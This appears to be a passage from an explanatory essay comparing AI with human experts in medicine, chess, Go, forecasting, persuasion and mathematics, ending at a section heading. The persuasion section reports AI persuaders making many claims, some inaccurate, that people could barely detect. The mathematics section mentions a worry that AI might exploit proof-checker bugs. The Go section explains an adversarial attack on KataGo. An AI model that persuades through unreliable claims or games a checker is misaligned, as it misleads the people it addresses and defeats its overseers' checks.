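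There is a little evidence on whether better GDPval scores lead people to use a model more. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared company departments and found that use of the most advanced models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval's tasks. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so gains on the benchmark would account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, and the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Use is also only a rough sign of value, since people may use a model because it is convenient or because their employer tells them to.

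## Medical trials of doctors, AI and doctors using AI

Hospitals usually introduce AI as an assistant that suggests a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor reviews before deciding. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that for many tasks this review will soon make care worse. Their essay appeared in August in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, whose chief executive was among those who disputed it.

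### The argument for AI working alone

The essay is about the thinking part of medicine and leaves surgery and childbirth to people. It reviews studies published since January 2024 and concludes that language models now match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It predicts that the gap will widen as models improve and as doctors who rely on them get out of practice.

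Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) argues that if AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will also be better than doctors and AI together, because the doctors will spoil more of its answers than they correct. One of its reasons is that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. Another is that doctors may lose the skills they need to catch the AI's errors, as some endoscopists have after using AI during colonoscopies. The article compares medicine to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017. It predicts that AI will be ready to do some medical tasks by itself by 2030.

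Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The other two, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, work at the University of Pennsylvania.

According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the authors dismissed a combined analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Some of the studies they rely on also used models that are now out of date. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because an old model's win suggests that newer models would win too, even though its loss would be weak evidence about them. The authors make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

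### Replies from Whyte and Ranji

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, which are considered the best evidence in medicine, and that some contradicted the essay. *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes his main example, a study in which members of the public struggled to get useful medical advice from chatbots.

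Whyte also objects to treating medicine as a set of separate tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he says that carrying out a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is good. A doctor has to combine the five tasks for one patient, who may have three illnesses and want to avoid hospital. An AI could outperform doctors on each task and still combine them badly. Most of the cited studies tested the tasks separately.

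Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), raises a different problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. People who try to improve hospitals distinguish the process of care, such as whether a doctor followed the guidelines, from its outcome, such as whether the patient recovered. They have learned over decades that better processes often don't produce better outcomes. Most of the evidence in the essay concerns processes. Even if AI's diagnoses were always right, some patients would do no better, perhaps because they would have recovered anyway or because they couldn't afford the treatment.

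Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. A system based on a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it had no effect on the trial's main outcome, how often treatment failed. The trial is direct evidence for Ranji's point but weaker evidence against the essay, because it tested clinicians who used AI. Emanuel could reply that the AI's advice did not help because of the clinicians.

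### Written cases

In most of the comparisons, doctors and AI work from a written description of a patient. The essay cites the 2025 version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which solved about four times as many cases as physicians who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Medical Economics describes a comparison on 56 difficult cases, with a budget of $8,000 for each, in which the system's tests also cost 19.1% less. In the 2026 version, the ratio fell to about 2.3 when doctors could use references. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as the doctors.

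Another comparison in the essay has a larger gap but a looser design. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. The other 75 cases could not explain much of the 44-point gap.

The best-known evidence about doctors working with AI is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues, who gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Doctors with their usual resources had a median score of 74%. Those who could also use GPT-4 did only slightly better, at 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

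Some of the same researchers suspected that the doctors had not known how to use the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, and the same cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise both. They randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered with their usual resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Two physicians scored the answers out of 19 without knowing their source, giving points for the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

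| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI clearly beat the usual resources. AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), explains that the figure for AI alone rests on only 30 answers, five for each case. With so few answers, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. It therefore does not show that assisted doctors matched the AI, and it gives no sign that they surpassed it.

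The 75% comes from the same doctors' first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis, rather than from a separate group. Some people improve an answer just by looking at it again, but that probably explains little of the gain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four points, these doctors raised their score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The researchers counted a total of 102 points gained through revisions and 13 lost.

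Between the two trials, the advantage of AI alone over doctors using it shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 5. The new instructions probably explain much of the change, although the later doctors also had more experience with AI (8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial). Better design can therefore remove most of the performance lost when doctors use AI.

The design still had a flaw. The researchers had told the AI to form its own opinion before considering the doctor's, but it didn't reliably do so, which made it much less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the AI had already seen the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them.

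### Emergency patients on paper

The emergency room study mentioned in the opening section comes closer to medical practice because it used real patients' records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) divided each of 79 randomly selected cases from a Boston emergency department into three stages. At each stage, OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians read the record up to that point and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could almost never tell which ones came from a machine.

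| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the emergency department | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model was ahead at every stage, and most clearly on arrival, when the record contained the least information. It led the better physician by nine patients on arrival and three at admission. The first lead is suggestive, but the second could easily be luck. The better of two randomly chosen physicians would also be expected to rank only around the 67th percentile of the profession.

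Brodeur and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the model had shown superhuman abilities in all their experiments, which also included several sets of written cases. Their results are more mixed. On 20 teaching cases, the model earned far more perfect scores than physicians for how it set out its reasoning, but it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter most in an emergency. When *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, the title no longer included "superhuman", according to the details in Medical Brief. The published version covers 76 emergency patients, and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the scores as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

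The patients were real, but neither the model nor the physicians in the comparison met them, which is unusual for physicians. The model worked from written documentation alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. Nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down. Emergency doctors also often need to decide who can wait, who needs a bed and what to do immediately, before anyone knows the diagnosis. Peter Brodeur himself warns, in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model could name the right diagnosis and also suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient.

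### When patients describe their own symptoms

Whyte's main example shows how much can depend on who writes the description. The work comes from Oxford, and its lead author also led the review of 445 benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Each person read a scenario about someone with symptoms, then had to name conditions that might explain them and decide how urgently to seek care.

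When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than people without a model. According to *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from UCSF's CODEX programme on diagnosis, people left out information, the models misunderstood them or gave inconsistent answers, and users did not always follow correct advice.

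Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study" in a reply published in Robert Wachter's newsletter post *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Wachter is a physician who thinks the best care will come from doctors using AI. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were not ill but were passing on someone else's symptoms, so a participant could turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache". A real patient would be less likely to make that mistake and could correct it if the AI asked again.

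This is a fair criticism of the 34.5%, which may well be too low for real patients. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the study, because the people without a model worked from the same second-hand scenarios and did at least as well. Wachter also points out that patients often don't know which details matter, and someone with a swollen leg may not realise that a recent flight could explain it. The three models have since been replaced, and newer ones are probably better at getting those details from users. But the study shows that an accurate model can be of little use to the person consulting it, much as beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial got little benefit from models that had outscored virologists.

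The chatbots in Bean's study failed to ask good questions, but an AI designed to interview patients might do better. Google's AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 159 simulated consultations. Specialist physicians judged it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of consultations and for taking a medical history in 85%, compared with 50% on both measures for primary care doctors. The gaps are wide, although these are graders' opinions, with the weaknesses of preference grading, and both sides had to type, which favours a language model. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, the physician Lee Schwamm says that a chatbot depends on the data it is given and "has no way to extract that information itself". That is true of a physical examination, but AMIE's results suggest it is too strong for a conversation.

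Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a study of real patients is even stronger evidence. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic, where an AI questioned the patient by chat and recommended treatment before a doctor took over. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' final decisions optimal in 67%. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, so they seem to have made good advice worse.

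However, the researchers did not know whether the doctors had read the AI's recommendations. If the doctors ignored them, the study compares AI with doctors working alone. The reviewers also knew which recommendations were the AI's, and they judged the decisions without following up on how the patients did. The study is the best evidence so far that AI can gather the information it needs from real people with common complaints, but it is much weaker evidence that doctors' review does harm.

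### Trials with patient outcomes

Few trials have measured what happened to patients, which is what Ranji asks for. The essay cites one from 2023 in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice assistant. They reached the best dose after a median of 15 days, while fewer than half of the group receiving ordinary care had reached it after 56 days. The software helped patients, but the trial had only 32 participants, and the assistant applied a dosing rule that clinicians had chosen. It was closer to the formulas that Paul Meehl studied than to a language model, and its advantage probably came from being able to check on patients every day.

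Breast cancer screening has produced much larger trials. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is the standard method, or with the help of AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, with a similar rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

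Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefited, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. These are more often dangerous, and a good screening method leaves fewer of them. The rate, published in early 2026, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI method was not much worse and may have been better. The researchers cannot yet compare deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

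This trial is better evidence than any of the written cases because it recorded what happened to a large number of ordinary patients. But it supports a different conclusion from the essay's. A radiologist looked at every scan, and the AI determined how much human attention each one received. No group in the trial used AI alone, so the results can't show whether the remaining radiologist helped.

In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) describes more accurate reading of medical images as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and notes that randomised trials have confirmed it. But Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes him as saying that the *JAMA* essay's broader claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that there are too few studies in real clinics. He attributes this to a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment, which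 makes it hard to test AI without a doctor in charge.

### When a doctor's review helps

Researchers in medical computing long assumed that a person and a computer would do better together than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a *BMJ* journal, calls this assumption the "fundamental theorem of informatics" and notes that recent results contradict it. A person improves on an AI's advice only by overruling it correctly more often than wrongly, which gets harder as the AI gets better.

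Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's diagnoses of 1,000 patients, corrects half of the AI's mistakes and overrules only 5% of its right answers.

| AI's accuracy alone (all figures invented) | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The doctor is equally skilled in all three rows. With the weakest AI the review adds six percentage points, and with the strongest it removes nearly four, because there are few mistakes left to correct and many right answers to spoil. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects is *c* and the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils is *s*, review helps only when

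(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a*·*s*

This doctor corrects as many answers as they spoil when the AI is about 91% accurate. Emanuel makes the same point to Southwick with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who catches half of that AI's mistakes would have to spoil fewer than about one in 2,000 of its right answers to improve on it.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that had compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The combination usually beat people working alone, so giving a doctor an AI can improve results even where adding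 a doctor to the AI makes them worse.

Later medical reviews point the same way, but less firmly. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that in studies comparing doctors, a language model, and doctors using the model, the doctors using the model did not always outperform the model alone. They consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. At least one result points the other way. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which the pooled opinions of several clinicians improved how AI models ranked possible diagnoses. Pooling cancels some individual errors, as it did for Goldberg's clinical psychologists, so a group may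 be able to improve a model's results even if any one of its members would make them worse.

This pattern isn't a law, though the essay presents it almost as one. In most such experiments, the person and the AI see the same information. But a doctor in a clinic may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug and was embarrassed to say so in the chat. This is a version of Meehl's broken leg, with the same risk that people find too many exceptions. But when the doctor really does have extra information, *c* can be high and *s* low.

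The doctor can also review fewer cases. Suppose the 98% accurate AI flags 50 of its 1,000 diagnoses as doubtful, and these include 10 of its 20 mistakes. A doctor who reviews only the flagged cases, with the same habits as before, corrects five mistakes and changes two right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 98.3%, compared with 94.1% when the doctor reviews every case. The Swedish screening programme similarly uses the AI's score to decide which scans a second radiologist reads. Reviewing only doubtful cases requires an AI that can identify which of its answers are doubtful, and language models have often been bad at this.

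Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. In the last row of the table, review corrected 10 mistakes and introduced 49. If the 10 were missed heart attacks and the 49 were unnecessary blood tests, most patients would want the review. Review would prevent as much harm as it caused if the corrected mistakes were, on average, about five times as harmful as the introduced ones. Studies that report only the percentage of correct diagnoses can't show whether review does more good than harm. Everett and colleagues call for assessments of how often, and how badly, AI advice worsens doctors' decisions.

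Wachter also objects that doctors do more than diagnose and prescribe. He compares them to hotel doormen, whose other services nobody notices until an automatic door replaces them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. This is a good argument for not letting doctors overrule a more accurate system by default, but it doesn't show that patients would do as well without a doctor, who could still explain the options and persuade them to take the treatment.

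The other service most often mentioned is responsibility. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the emergency study, and Andrew Parsons argue that doctors must stay accountable for treatment decisions even where AI diagnoses better (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They mean weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk, which no measure of diagnostic accuracy covers. But a doctor can be accountable for a decision without redoing every step that led to it. Doctors already take responsibility for treatments based on laboratory results they cannot check themselves.

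## Contests and problems scored by outcomes

A chess game has a result within hours that depends only on the players' moves, whereas patients' outcomes can take years to appear and depend on much besides the doctor. Forecasts and mathematical proofs are also right or wrong regardless of what a grader thinks. In such fields, results can show that an AI is better than every expert even if no expert can see why its choices are better.

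### Measuring a gap that nobody can see

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Chess programs have since improved so much that a grandmaster watching two of the best play each other could not tell from the moves how far above human level they are. Ratings can measure this gap because they are calculated from the results of games alone.

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system behind most chess ratings, which AI testers have borrowed to rank models. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, and a draw counts as half a point, the higher-rated player's expected share of the points is

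1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76% of the available game points, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them.

The formula can compare players who have never met. A lead of 200 rating points means odds of about 3.16 to 1, and the odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If an old program leads the best human by 200 rating points, and each of three later programs leads the one before it by another 200, the newest should score about 100 game points (3.16⁴) for every one the human scores.

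In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, had a rating of about 2,840, and Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, had about 3,650 on a leading list of computer ratings. With a gap of roughly 800 points, Carlsen could expect about two draws and 98 losses in 100 games. People and programs now rarely play each other, so their ratings are on separate scales and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. But even with a 500-point gap, Carlsen would score only about five points in 100 games. No other claim that AI exceeds experts has such strong support, because in chess the program is compared with the best player in the world and tested on the whole game.

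### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

Elo's formula places all players on a single scale of strength, so anyone who usually beats the champion should also beat the players the champion beats. Researchers found a clear exception in the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. KataGo, a later free program, is even stronger.

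In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and which it could consult to predict replies. An early version won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under the scoring rules that computers use. A later version won by capturing stones. It built a small, secure group, let KataGo surround the group with a large ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

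The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet ordinary amateurs could easily beat the program. One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the program's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help. Since Pelrine beats KataGo, KataGo beats the champions, and the champions beat Pelrine, a single number for each player cannot represent all three results.

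KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these attacks to the program's training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the repaired version along with two repairs of their own. In one, they trained KataGo against a succession of new attackers, and in the other they used a different kind of neural network. Some of the repairs worked against the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, in one case winning about 91% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Today's Go programs may be harder to beat than those of 2024, but only tests with newly trained attackers could show that.

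Whether KataGo exceeds human experts depends partly on who its opponents are. If it scores 99% against most people, and one opponent in a hundred knows the trick for beating it and holds it to 5%, its average score falls only to about 98%. But in a contest the opponent chooses the situation, so once the trick is public, any opponent with enough at stake will learn it. A human professional would see that the ring of stones was in danger, and one who did lose this way would be wary in the next game. KataGo is therefore far stronger than any human at Go as people normally play it, but it is not reliably better against an opponent who has studied it. Weaknesses of this kind matter much more in a program that screens payments for fraud, where criminals will search for them, than in one that reads mammograms, because tumours do not adapt to avoid detection.

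### Two forecasting contests with different results

Forecasting tournaments guard against memorised answers by asking questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Today's AI forecasters take questions on almost any subject and look up the facts themselves, unlike the formulas that beat professionals decades ago.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, the news agency AFP reported. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters tied with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August.

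Metaculus, the forecasting site that ran both contests, describes the spring round of the team contest. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The organisers picked the professionals for their forecasting records and the ten bots for their scores on a separate set of questions, so luck on the questions both teams answered could not help a bot qualify. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, whereas the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

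For each such question, the bots' score was 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0 is a tie. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would score about −18.

| Period | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
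| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 |
| May to August 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score roughly −20 if they gave 49% to events that the professionals gave 60%. They would score −0.26 if they gave those events 59.8%. The reported significance level (p = 0.935) implies a margin of error of about six points in the score either way, so either team could be slightly better. But the summer result rules out a gap like the one in 2025.

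According to Wilson, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Larger teams of bots did worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The cup result is compatible with this because the human competition was different. People enter the cup if they have the time and inclination, whereas Metaculus recruited its ten professionals. The cup also ranks entrants by total points, which favours bots that answer every question over people who only have time for some. Luck can also affect the result of a single contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled, AIs would still have taken both of the top two places about 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). De Neufville works with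 a company that makes AI forecasters, but he compares cup results to exhibition matches and gives more weight to head-to-head tests.

He attributes the bots' progress largely to the amount of research they can do. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. This may be why the bots have caught up with people without having better judgment.

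### How good were the superforecasters?

Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with them. One also ranked above them for the first time on questions from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and had not answered the newer questions, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

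Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. It mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where the professionals' forecasts were current and they could confer.

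Good Judgment also complains about models copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that only repeats the market's price could match good human forecasters without any forecasting skill, so a test of forecasting should report the market's score alongside the AI's and the experts' scores.

By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. The evidence that it equals them is stronger than the evidence that it beats them. He says it is unresolved whether AI can handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are closer to what a government or company needs to know, but they are harder to score because the condition may never occur.

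### Changing people's minds

Persuasion also has a measurable outcome, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In the study from the opening section, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in Britain rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Some then chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Others had a neutral chat about something non-political, and the table shows each group's effect relative to that neutral chat.

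| Persuader | Extra shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 were also coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their average was slightly higher with coaching, but the difference could have been due to chance.

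None of the individual persuaders did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for luck, and the highest estimate for any of them was 9.9 points. The study therefore compares AI with the best individuals in a strong group, unlike most studies of AI and experts. Experienced salespeople or politicians might still do better, and the canvassers normally rely on talking to people in person.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to give the charity part of a £1 payment. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

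Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The effect on giving had also disappeared when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The lasting difference between AI and human persuaders is therefore small, though a short-lived effect may be enough for a campaign in the week before an election.

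### Whether speed and volume are part of expertise

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When held to similar limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so its lead probably came from how much it could write.

Speed should probably count as part of expertise. Chess players compete against a clock, and an emergency doctor who finds the right answer an hour late has failed. Likewise, an AI that writes fast enough to make its case five times as fully in the same conversation is better at changing minds by text.

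The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across the study's groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A persuader can therefore score about as well with false claims as with true ones. The AI exceeded these experts at changing minds, which is a canvasser's job, but making many unreliable claims would be a fault in someone advising a minister on the same policy.

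### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A famous unsolved problem lets us compare an AI with everyone who has ever tried to solve it, not only with the people who take part in a persuasion or forecasting contest. One such problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers *s* greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, the function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a trillion must be within about 1.1 million of the true number, which is nearly 38 billion.

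On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement about how they worked. Alpöge says he set the direction. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that already worked together in a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

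He gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians have long been able to prove a similar statement about functions instead of whole numbers. One version of that proof depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, which requires differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of "theta lifts", a technique for moving information between different families of functions, and suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

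The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers completed within a day. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people confirmed that the proof compiled without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent programs checked the proof from a plain exported file, so that no hidden code in the original could interfere.

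The last check mattered especially because AI had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in such discoveries that year, and a worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had not seen any AI do this unasked. His own checker, one of those used, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore correct, although nobody yet understands all of it.

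### Other mathematical results

The proof followed six months of rapid progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recounts that in May an OpenAI model settled a well-known question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

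Models have also come close to a perfect score on the hardest mathematics exam. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. But mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems, so even a perfect score could only match their work. Epoch AI now has a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

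### Why open problems are such strong evidence

Testing an AI on a problem that the best experts have failed to solve avoids most of the weaknesses of other tests. The solution can't be in the training data, because nobody had one. Experts' opinions don't limit the score, as they do when graders choose between two reports. The AI also has to beat far stronger competition than a panel of volunteers. For the Riemann hypothesis, for example, that competition includes the best of the many mathematicians who have worked on it since 1859.

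The result was also hard to predict, which is evidence that the problem wasn't easier than it looked. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. Claude also failed to predict the result. According to Mowshowitz, it gave a proof by such methods a 0.05% chance over a 40-day window.

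Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. If he repairs it, he will disprove the claim that no person could have proved the hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude will still have been first.

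### What the solved problems leave open

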